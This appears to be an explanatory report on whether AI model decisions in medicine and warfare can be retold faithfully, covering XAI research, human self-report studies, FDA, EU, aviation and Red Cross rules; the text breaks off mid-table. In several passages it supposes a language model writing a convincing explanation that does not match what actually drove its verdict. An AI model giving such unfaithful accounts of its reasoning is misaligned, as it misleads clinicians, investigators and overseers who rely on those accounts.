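# Testing whether an AI model's decisions can be explained well enough for life-and-death use

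## What it means to retell a model's decision as a chain of reasons

Hospitals and armed forces use AI models to help decide which patient needs a bed or which object on a screen is a target, and a mistake in these decisions can kill. When a person makes such a decision, others usually expect that person to be able to give reasons for it. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) study whether and how anyone can give reasons for a model's decision. They have developed many methods but have not settled on a definition of an explanation.

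Liz O'Sullivan resigned from the AI company Clarifai over its willingness to sell technology for autonomous weapons. In her essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), she wrote that even the programmers of a machine-learning system often cannot know why it reached its output. When the question is "Why did you kill that person", she argued, having no answer "simply will not do".

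In a hospital, someone might need to know why a model recommended sending a patient home. Rich Caruana and his colleagues were building models to identify low-risk pneumonia patients, whom doctors could then treat as outpatients. One model, made of readable rules, included the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern in the records was real because, as Caruana (2017) explained in *Transparent ML*, asthmatics tended to seek care sooner and hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care, so fewer of them died. According to Caruana's AAAS conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a model that used the pattern to decide admissions might have suggested keeping asthmatics out of hospital. The team had also trained a neural network that was accurate on test data, and chose not to use it on patients.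 The network had probably learned the same pattern, but in a form nobody could read.

### One patient, five kinds of model

Imagine a pneumonia patient aged 70 who is breathing fast, has normal blood pressure and has a history of asthma. Five models have all picked up the asthma pattern, and all five put the patient in the low-risk group. Each belongs to a different model class, meaning a family of models built the same way. The decision path, the sequence of steps from this input to this output, takes a different form in each. (The numbers below are invented.)

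A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Here the first test is for asthma. A "yes" leads to a test for low blood pressure, and a "no" on that test leads to "low risk". The decision path is this route from the first test to "low risk".

A linear score adds up points. Being over 65 counts 2, fast breathing 2, low blood pressure 3 and asthma −2, and a total of 3 or more means high risk. This patient is over 65, is breathing fast and has asthma, so the path to the decision is the sum 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, which is below the high-risk threshold.

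In a tree ensemble, a training program grows hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample of past patients, and the ensemble gives the output that most trees give. Boosted trees, a related design, instead add up small corrections from successive trees. Suppose 290 of 500 trees in an ensemble give "low risk" for a patient. Anyone can read the branch the patient followed in any one tree. But some of the 290 trees reached "low risk" through asthma and others never tested for it, so no single branch is the reason for the result.

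A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function after each sum. A toy version has two intermediate units. Here *a* stands for age over 65, *b* for fast breathing and *s* for asthma, and each equals 1 for this patient. Normal blood pressure counts as 0, so it adds nothing to the sums.

- first unit: max(0, 0.8*a* + 0.9*b* − 0.5*s*) = 1.2
- second unit: max(0, −0.4*a* + 0.7*b* + 0.6*s*) = 0.9
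- output: *z* = 1.1 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.87, which the function 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns into a risk of about 0.70

With a cut-off of 0.75, the patient goes home. A reader who takes the time can check every step, but neither unit corresponds to a named medical concept, and asthma has a positive weight in one and a negative weight in the other. Networks in practical use have thousands to billions of such weights.

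A language model is a very large neural network that takes in text and generates text one fragment at a time. Given the admission note, it might write a paragraph about the patient's stable blood pressure and then the words "treat at home". Either the paragraph or the computation that generated both the paragraph and the verdict could be taken for the decision path. The computation certainly led to the verdict. The paragraph may have influenced the verdict, since each new fragment depends on the text before it, or it may have had little effect.

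Every model has a decision path. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, write regressions, trees and networks in one common form, as graphs whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry data from one operation to the next. These classes of model differ in whether a person can follow the path. An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow without a second tool. A black box is a model whose workings are hidden, or are open but too complex to follow. Mittelstadt draws the same distinction in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, gave the usual classification, in which single trees and logistic regression (a close relative of the linear score) are intelligible and boosted trees, random forests and neural networks are not. They noted that the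 intelligible models are often significantly less accurate. A model's class is only a rough guide, though, because a score with two thousand terms is hard for anyone to hold in mind. Merry and colleagues argue that a large regression may fail to be explainable where a sparse neural network could succeed.

### What the account has to answer

A decision narrative is an account, in ordinary language, of the steps and reasons that led to a model's output. Lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard worked out what such an account must contain by looking at what American law asks of human decision-makers. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, concluded that it should answer at least one of three questions:

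1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or different-looking cases the same one?

For the imaginary patient, we can read the answers to all three questions directly from the linear score. Age and breathing raised the total, and asthma lowered it. Without asthma, the total would have been 4 and the patient would have stayed. The woman in the next bed, who had the same age and breathing but no asthma, stayed for that reason. For the toy network, someone has to redo the arithmetic with *s* = 0, which gives a risk of about 0.85 and the same conclusion.

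Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that this kind of probing is usually enough, and that no one needs to trace "the flow of bits" through the system. They treat the explanation as a separate, simpler rule that takes the same input as the model and makes its own prediction. The rule is faithful around a given case if its predictions match the model's for that case and for slightly changed versions of the input. An examiner can then count how often the predictions match and find the cases where they don't.

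This works only if the inputs correspond to terms people use. A tree has an input called "asthma", but a language model takes a whole note as input, and deleting the word "asthma" may leave an inhaler on the medication list that carries the same information. A targeting system that works from video has only pixels as inputs, so an examiner has no "holding a weapon" input to switch off. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think designers can train systems to map raw inputs onto such terms, provided someone lists the terms in advance, but after an unforeseen death, the term that matters may well be one that nobody listed.

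An account can answer all three questions and still be false. It is faithful if it matches what the model did, and convincing if it satisfies the person who hears it. In the pneumonia case, "The patient has asthma, so the risk is low" is faithful, but any chest physician would object to it at once. "Blood pressure is normal and the patient is stable" would be convincing but would hide the fault. The faithful account was useful to Caruana's team because it was hard to believe. The risk of a merely convincing account is greatest with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output. Many of these methods build a simpler model that imitates the black box, and Mittelstadt cautions that the imitation is at best a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original.

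An explanation can also be faithful to the model without being true about the world. Merry and colleagues state that a complete and valid explanation can describe a model that is wrong.

Accounts also differ in scope. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) separates local interpretability, which means knowing the reasons for one decision, from global interpretability, which means knowing what patterns the model contains in general. An inquest into one death needs a local account. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs a global one, because the decision affects future patients, and a hundred sound local accounts of patients without asthma would never reveal the asthma rule. Global accounts are much harder to get. Mittelstadt notes that a person can understand a whole model only if it is fairly simple, with few features, interactions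 or rules.

An evaluator therefore has to judge separately whether a model's decisions can be retold truthfully and whether the retelling is enough to justify letting lives depend on the model. The asthma rule meets the first test but not the second. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that people accept aircraft collision avoidance systems without any explanation, because the problem is well studied and the systems have proved themselves in use. They trace the need for explanation to incompleteness, which means that nobody can list every way the system might fail or write down everything its users want from it. Medicine and war both seem to fit that description. Even a good record would not answer O'Sullivan's question. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that statistics on overall performance cannot be used to assign blame or innocence for a particular decision.

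### Why intuition does not serve an auditor

Until recently, researchers mostly settled the first question by intuition. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed in 2017 that work in the field either declared some model class interpretable and improved models within it, or showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be somehow interpretable. Both approaches rely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They accepted human judgement as a reasonable first check on whether humans can understand something, but objected that it leaves too many questions unanswered. These include whether a decision tree with four thousand tests is as interpretable as one with four, how a model that uses few features compares with one that uses few typical examples, and whether a bedside decision and a long scientific study need the same kind of interpretability.

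Merry and colleagues apply the complaint to regulation, arguing that a standard of this sort "is not auditable". Two inspectors can disagree about the same model and have no procedure for finding out who is right, so neither a manufacturer nor a regulator can show whether the standard has been met. They also separate two claims that are easily confused. A model is explainable if a verified explanation of it could exist, and explained once somebody has produced one. A vendor who says the product "is only a regression" has claimed at most that it is explainable. Their replacement, which is one attempt at a standard an auditor could use, is a test that requires a checked explanation for every part of a model and every combination of parts.

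### How well people report their own reasons

Psychologists have good evidence that people are often wrong about the reasons for their own decisions, yet those who demand reasons from a model assume that a human decision-maker could give them.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the classic source, describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised a list of word pairs. Eight of the pairs were cues. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, should make a student more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average the cues doubled the rate of such answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said that they liked the Tide box, or that their mother used Tide. When the experimenters asked directly whether the words had affected their answers,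 about a third of the students said they probably had, but these reports matched the cues' actual effects poorly. For some answers no student reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than the cues could have influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their choices, they report causes they judge plausible rather than causes they have observed. Their reports will therefore be accurate when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible, which matters when comparing people with machines.

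Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch the error in individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once in 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% when every later sign of suspicion was counted. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Raters who did not know which reports were which found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those about real choices.

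Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed but were too polite to say so. Later work supports this. Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the wording of the two sets of reasons by computer and found very few differences. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas on people who had just tasted or smelled them and found that they detected no more than a third of the switches.

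The most vivid cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the brain's hemispheres to treat epilepsy. In *Michael S. Gazzaniga*, a memoir of his research, Gazzaniga describes the patient P.S., who saw a chicken claw with his left hemisphere, which controls speech, and a snow scene with his right. Asked to pick related pictures, he chose a chicken with one hand and a snow shovel with the other. He explained that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". Gazzaniga attributes such answers to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that makes sense of actions whose causes it cannot access, as he also did in Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). More recent work, including *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study of another patient, suggests that the hemispheres are less completely separated than the classic account held. These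 patients show that a system with no knowledge of the cause can produce a fluent explanation, but not how often this happens in an intact brain.

In *I, Black Box*, Molly Kovite (2019), a lawyer with the American Red Cross and an officer in the US Army Reserve, uses this evidence in an argument about weapons. She writes that critics of military AI assume that when a human pulls the trigger, commanders can find out why and correct what went wrong. If people misreport their reasons, she argues, commanders always had less control than it seemed, and a machine that could explain itself accurately could make decisions in war easier to correct. XAI researchers had warned that it is unethical to win users' trust with a simplified description whose limits they cannot see. Kovite replies that humans ordinarily explain themselves this way.

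Some of Kovite's cases support her argument better than others. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, gave several reasons and also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut". Kovite thinks the feeling probably drove his decision. But his stated reasons, such as the small number of missiles and the lack of confirmation from ground radar, were noticeable and plausible causes, which Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report correctly. In Afghanistan in 2011, American soldiers called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they mistook for armed men digging a fighting position. In Kunduz in 2015, an aircrew member asked whether the people outside a building might be civilians and was told that they were hostile because the Taliban held the compound. The building was a Doctors Without Borders hospital, and the strike killed about 40 civilians.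 Both attacks resulted from failures of perception and checking, not misreported reasons, though a truthful account of the soldiers' reasoning might have exposed those failures.

The larger gap is that Kovite's conclusion depends on machines whose explanations are faithful, and evidence about people cannot show that they are. A language model could generate a plausible explanation beside its verdict that is as unfaithful as the students' explanations were. Whether or not a machine should have to meet the human standard, an examiner can run it again on the same patient with the asthma removed. Nisbett and Wilson could not have one student choose again without the cue, so they could detect the influence of "ocean-moon" only by comparing groups of students. Doshi-Velez and colleagues list the ability to reproduce decisions among the strengths of AI systems compared with human decision-makers,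 alongside freedom from social pressure. They also note that designers must build the system to store what it used, since a model, unlike a doctor, keeps no memory of a case by default.

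## What medical, aviation and European Union rules already ask for

Several laws already require some explanation of what a civilian AI system does. They differ on who must understand the system and what that person must understand about it. None sets a level of evidence at which an explanation counts as good enough. An assessor must first work out which law applies, which depends mostly on where people will use the system and for what purpose.

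| Rule | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law (software for clinicians) | the clinician | the basis of a recommendation about one patient | the software becomes a regulated medical device |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | the organisation that uses the system | how to interpret and use the output | no lawful sale in the EU, and possible fines |
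| EU AI Act, Article 14 | the person who oversees the system | its abilities, its limits and its output | the same |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | the person affected by a decision | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | a breach of that person's right |
| EU data protection law, Article 15 | the person whose data the system used | the procedure and principles behind the result | an authority or court can order an explanation |
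| EU aviation proposals | engineers and investigators; crews | different things for each | the applicant has not shown compliance |

The AI Act exempts military systems, which answer to defence policy and the law of war.

### Software that a clinician can check

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. In December 2016 Congress took some of this software out of the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency explains where it draws the line in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force. A transcript by a regulatory consultancy, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), dates the document to 29 January 2026 and notes that it replaced a version of 6 January. The guidance does not bind anyone, but the statute does. Under the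 statute, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a single blood test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

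Only the last condition is a test of explanation. Software that fails any of the others is a device, however clear its explanations are. A neural network that reads X-rays fails one of the others, so it is a device whether or not it can be explained.

The FDA recommends that, to pass this test, a developer tell the professional in plain language what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it uses. They should also summarise the method, describe the data behind it and report the results of clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether the evidence applies to their own patients. With each recommendation, the software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing or look wrong.

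Most of this concerns the evidence behind the model, and much less concerns how it reached a particular decision. The agency accepts "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a general approach a developer might summarise, so the test does not exclude any model class by name. But its worked examples show that a good summary is not enough. One imaginary product analyses a woman's medical record, including the written report of her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. The developer has trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and reported its overall performance, and the doctor has plenty of time. The product still fails because the doctor cannot tell what information from the record it considered, whether the developer used independent data to validate it, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

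Two further examples both search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer software is not classed as a medical device because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression software does neither, so it is classed as one.

A developer could meet much of this for the pneumonia points score with a printed card. The doctor would see four inputs and their points, notice that asthma lowers the total, and overrule the result. With the tree ensemble, the doctor can see the inputs, but identifying the key variables takes a further method that summarises 500 trees. The language model is harder still, because the paragraph it writes may leave out the factors that determined its output. The FDA notes that developers may need to test whether users can work with the information.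 It does not describe a test of whether the variables on the doctor's screen are the ones that drove the output, so a convincing but unfaithful explanation could go undetected.

### When there is no time to check

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot pass the independent-review test, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It bases this on automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse when they must act quickly. Products that fail include an alarm for sepsis or stroke and a tool that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre.

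How the model works makes no difference here. One of the failing products applies a scoring algorithm to a radiologist's report on a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a particular drug. The product would still be a device even if a doctor could work out the score by hand.

Nobody has defined how soon a decision must come for it to be time-critical. In January 2026 the agency moved the rule from the third condition to the fourth. As the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the overall approach stayed the same and so did the uncertainty. An assessor has to reason from the FDA's examples:

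- Software that predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test can stay outside device regulation. The same software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.
- An estimate of the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant can stay outside. A prediction of death in hospital from near real-time measurements cannot, if its purpose is to guide immediate escalation of care.
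- A tool that uses readings such as daily heart rate to predict whether a heart-failure patient will need hospital treatment counts as time-critical, so the line cannot be a matter of minutes.

Software that lists guideline-based tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms can also fall outside the definition of a device if it passes the explanation test. A tool that puts one patient in a low-risk group and recommends sending the patient home tonight would probably be a device, whichever of the five models it contained. Its recommendation is something close to a directive, and the hospital has to make the decision within hours.

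Software that counts as a device can still be sold, but its maker has to follow the rules for devices, which grow stricter from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk). Riskier products usually need the agency's permission before sale, which depends mainly on whether the product is safe and effective. In effect, American law lets a maker either show the clinician the basis of each recommendation or show the regulator that the product works. For a sepsis alarm, where a mistake can kill within hours, the maker has to satisfy the regulator, even if it can explain each alarm to the clinician.

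The FDA can give this permission to products that contain a language model. It cleared one, UpDoc, on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). UpDoc is a narrow product used under a clinician's supervision, and Innolitics describes it as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". If that is right, the language model handles the conversation with the patient, while fixed rules that a reviewer can read determine the medical content.

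In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should assess generative AI in general. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes examining a product somewhat as the medical profession examines a doctor, with standard tests first, then trials in more realistic settings, then checks during use. The agency would ask for more evidence for products that act more independently or whose errors would do more harm. The FDA's web page for the paper states that it is not guidance, even in draft, and proposes no change of policy.

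Innolitics lists the ten abilities that the FDA's discussion paper proposes to test. They include recognising an emergency, expressing doubt where the evidence is contested, communicating clearly and giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question. The list does not include giving the true reasons for an answer. Developers would set acceptance criteria in advance, and for questions without a single right answer they might compare the product with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". These criteria would judge performance, and even for that the required levels are still missing. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency has not indicated how much scrutiny each level of risk would bring. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

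### Three readers in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has three articles that require explanations of "high-risk" systems, each for a different audience. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, or because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

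Article 13 protects the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must make it transparent enough for the deployer to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

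Article 13 does not clearly require anyone to describe a model's decision path. Suppose the toy network gives a pneumonia patient a risk of 0.70. A hospital could correctly interpret this to mean that about 70 in 100 such patients do badly, without knowing how the network arrived at the number. The wording supports a provider who argues that good statistics and clear instructions are enough, but it also supports a hospital that replies it cannot use the output "appropriately" for an asthmatic without knowing how asthma affected the number.

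Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a running system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias. The FDA treats this bias as a reason not to count a doctor's review when it is hurried, whereas the EU expects the provider and deployer to help the overseer resist it. Whether people manage to resist it needs to be tested in trials with real users.

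Article 86 gives people the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision rests on the system's output and, in the person's view, significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. These explanations concern the decision as a whole. A hospital might therefore meet the requirement without mentioning the asthma rule, by answering that the software put the patient in the low-risk group and that the doctor relied on this and on a normal blood pressure.

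The right is also limited to the uses in Annex III, apart from critical infrastructure, so it would cover a system for emergency triage but not a diagnostic system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties in these articles now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They apply to high-risk AI inside products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

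Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, which makes its start date harder to settle. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act still generally applies from 2 August 2026 and that the amendment postpones only certain duties and kinds of system. On that basis, people already have the right to an explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the provisions that define "high-risk". A hospital could argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027, so a careful assessor would prepare for the earlier date without assuming that a court will enforce it.

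Once Articles 13 and 14 apply, a provider cannot lawfully put a system that fails either one on the EU market, and it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system against words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriately", which have no set measure. Danish Standards says the delay came partly because lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines that turn the legal requirements into concrete processes. If Europe ever adopts a measurable threshold for explanations, those standards are the most likely place for it.

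### Why a formula is not an explanation

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has ruled on what makes an explanation meaningful in a case about credit. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice's press release, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

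The customer then had to go to court over what that information should include. According to the Swiss financial-law centre CDBF, the Administrative Court in Vienna thought it should include at least the data, the mathematical formula behind the score and the concrete values that went with it. The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gave its judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

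The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain the procedures and principles it actually applied, according to a summary by the law blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2025). The explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the system used and how far different data would have led to a different result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. A customer who receives only a formula cannot tell, for example, whether a wrong entry in their file lost them the contract. The Court stressed that the purpose of the explanation is to let the person understand the decision and challenge it.

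This ruling separates the model classes in an interesting way. For a small decision tree, the list of all steps might be two lines long, and a patient could understand it. For the toy network, the list of all steps is the arithmetic with its two intermediate units, which is the kind of disclosure that the judges rejected. But the network can still pass the part about different data, because someone can run it again. The pneumonia patient's risk was 0.70, and the cut-off for staying in hospital was 0.75. Changing one input at a time gives:

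- under 65 instead of over: 0.45, so the patient still goes home
- normal breathing instead of fast: 0.56, so the patient still goes home
- no asthma instead of asthma: 0.85, so the patient stays

A layperson can understand that list and see that asthma made the difference. Producing it took three runs of the model and no inspection of its weights. The method becomes harder to use as models grow. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million combinations, so somebody has to choose which changes to report, and a careless or self-interested choice could hide the one that matters. With a language model, even a single change is hard to define, because removing the asthma diagnosis from a patient's record still leaves the inhaler on the medication list.

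The company must also describe what it "actually applied". If it reported the principles of a post-hoc imitation instead of those of the model itself, its explanation could be clear but would describe the wrong thing. The Vienna court had asked about checking the accuracy of what a company discloses, and the judgment at least gives officials a way to do so. CDBF explains that a company cannot use business secrecy to keep the information from the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. An expert could compare the explanation with the model itself, even if the customer never sees the model.

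The ruling has limited reach for life-and-death systems. The right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so a hospital might avoid this duty by showing that a doctor made the decision and used the score as one piece of evidence. The GDPR also does not protect the data of the dead, so after a fatal mistake the family would need another law to obtain the explanation that the patient could have demanded.

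### Engineers and crews in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for different explanations for people on the ground and people in the cockpit. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers systems that assist a human and systems that work with one as a team. EASA lists explainability among the new ideas that data-driven AI requires, along with "learning assurance" (evidence that developers trained and tested the model soundly) and defining the conditions in which the system may operate.

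Some of the explainability objectives serve engineers, certification staff and accident investigators. An applicant for approval has to identify these people, work out what each needs to know about the model, and choose methods that provide that information. The system also has to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct its behaviour after an incident. All three groups have training and time, so a long technical account may suit them.

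Other objectives serve the pilots or air traffic controllers who use the system. For each output, the applicant has to decide what the user needs explained, in how much detail and when, given how urgent the situation is. A pilot who has seconds to avoid another aircraft may need only the instruction and a sign of how reliable it is, and can get the reasons after the flight. The explanation has to be clear and help the user judge whether the output is appropriate. The system should also warn the user when conditions move outside those for which its developers tested it.

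EASA and the FDA handle time pressure differently. For sepsis alarms, the FDA concluded that a hurried professional cannot review the basis of a recommendation, so it relies on its own review of the software instead. EASA asks the applicant to fit the explanation to the time available and to keep a fuller one for later. Aviation can do this partly because approval already depends on extensive safety evidence, so nobody relies on the pilot's understanding alone.

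Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aircraft, but the AI Act requires the EU to take them into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA began that work with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, guidance, and "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods EASA accepts as proof that an applicant has met a rule. EASA wrote it in response to the part of the AI Act that contains the two articles, and says it expects the new material to maintain the current level of safety.

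The proposal keeps explainability as a separate element, alongside technical robustness and human oversight. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation press article, EASA says it would classify systems by how much authority they have and further adjust the assurance requirements according to their effect on safety. In slides from November 2025, EASA also rearranged parts of the concept paper, moving an objective about how people interact with AI into explainability and over-reliance on AI into human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together. An assessor who looks only under "explainability" would therefore miss the material on pilots who trust the system too much.

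The public had three months to comment. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act requirements that the first proposal was meant to address. A proposal does not bind applicants, but it is a good guide to what the agency will want to see. It does not set a pass mark. The concept paper leaves applicants to define how much explanation each reader needs and to show that they have provided it, so in practice the level is whatever an applicant can justify to the agency.

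### Technical standards

The law gives assessors no threshold for sufficient evidence, and the stated scope of the most relevant technical standard, ISO/IEC TS 6254, does not include setting one. Two international standards bodies published the document in September 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as covering methods for meeting the objectives that different groups, including industry, policy makers and end users, have for the explainability and interpretability of machine-learning models. It also includes guidance on which methods suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life. The document is a technical specification, which companies use voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

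The US National Institute of Standards and Technology took a shorter route and wrote four principles. In its report of September 2021, NIST (2021) proposed that an explainable system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs and processes (*explanation*)
- give explanations that individual users can understand (*meaningful*)
- give explanations that correctly reflect how the system generated the output (*explanation accuracy*)
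- operate only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is confident enough in its output (*knowledge limits*)

The principle of knowledge limits comes closest to setting a threshold, because it includes the phrase "sufficient confidence", but it gives no figure. It also applies to the output rather than the explanation, so a pneumonia model for adults should not score an infant, however well the score could be explained.

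NIST's list is useful for judging a decision narrative because it separates *meaningful* from *explanation accuracy*. The FDA's independent-review test and Article 86 mostly concern whether a reader can understand and use an account. NIST's third principle covers whether the account is faithful. A short decision tree can satisfy both principles with one document, because the path the patient followed is also an explanation the patient can read. To meet both with a neural network, a developer has to produce a readable account and a separate proof that it matches the network's arithmetic. The principles do not specify how close the match must be.

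## What military policy and the law of war ask for

States at war must follow international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that limit how they may fight. Its main rules require attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and to take every feasible precaution to spare civilians. These rules do not mention AI or explanations, so the legal case for explainable weapons rests on an inference that commanders cannot obey the rules unless they understand a weapon well enough to know what it will hit. Lawyers and officials disagree about how much understanding that takes.

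### The Red Cross criterion

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes humanitarian law but cannot make it. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), covers weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and strike targets without human intervention. Such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, which is a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The *Rolling text* (2025) from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) uses a similar definition.

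The person who launches such a weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when or where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active.

Customary law already bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which users cannot direct at a specific military objective or limit in their effects as the law requires. The ICRC argues that this ban covers black-box weapons, because users who cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output cannot direct it at a chosen objective. It calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". The ICRC wants a treaty to make the ban explicit and expects it to cover certain swarms and weapons that incorporate machine learning. It worries most about weapons whose functioning can change after launch.

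This argument depends mainly on prediction. Artillery crews direct shells without being able to explain the chemistry of the propellant, so a weapon could in principle be opaque and still hit what its user intends. The ICRC is inconsistent about whether people must also understand how a weapon functions. In its discussion of indiscriminate weapons, it recommends banning those whose *effects* people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In its closing recommendations, it applies the ban to weapons whose *functioning and effects* the user cannot understand, predict and explain.

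For example, a drone might circle over a valley for 40 minutes, look for mobile missile launchers and dive on the first one it recognises. An account of its effects might be: "It strikes large wheeled vehicles that carry a long tube. In trials it struck 96 of the 100 launchers it passed, and 2 of 100 fuel tankers." An account of its inner steps in one strike might be: "It chose this vehicle because of the tube and the radio signal." A commander who knows that tankers supply a village in the valley can use the account of effects to keep the drone away, while an investigator who wants to know why it hit a bus needs the account of its inner steps.

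The ICRC's idea of functioning is fairly modest. Users should understand how the sensors work, how the target profile is defined, and what the weapon may do in the circumstances of use, including how it might fail. They should be able to predict its effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". An assessor applying this standard would ask for those descriptions and for evidence that the predictions come true, but would not have to trace a network's arithmetic. How hard that is depends on the model class:

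| Model in the system | Account of its effects | Account of its inner steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or points score that uses length, axles and radio signals | A reader can work it out from the rules | The same rules, applied to one vehicle |
| Tree ensemble that uses the same inputs | Testers have to run it on many vehicles | Each tree is readable, but the result is a vote of hundreds |
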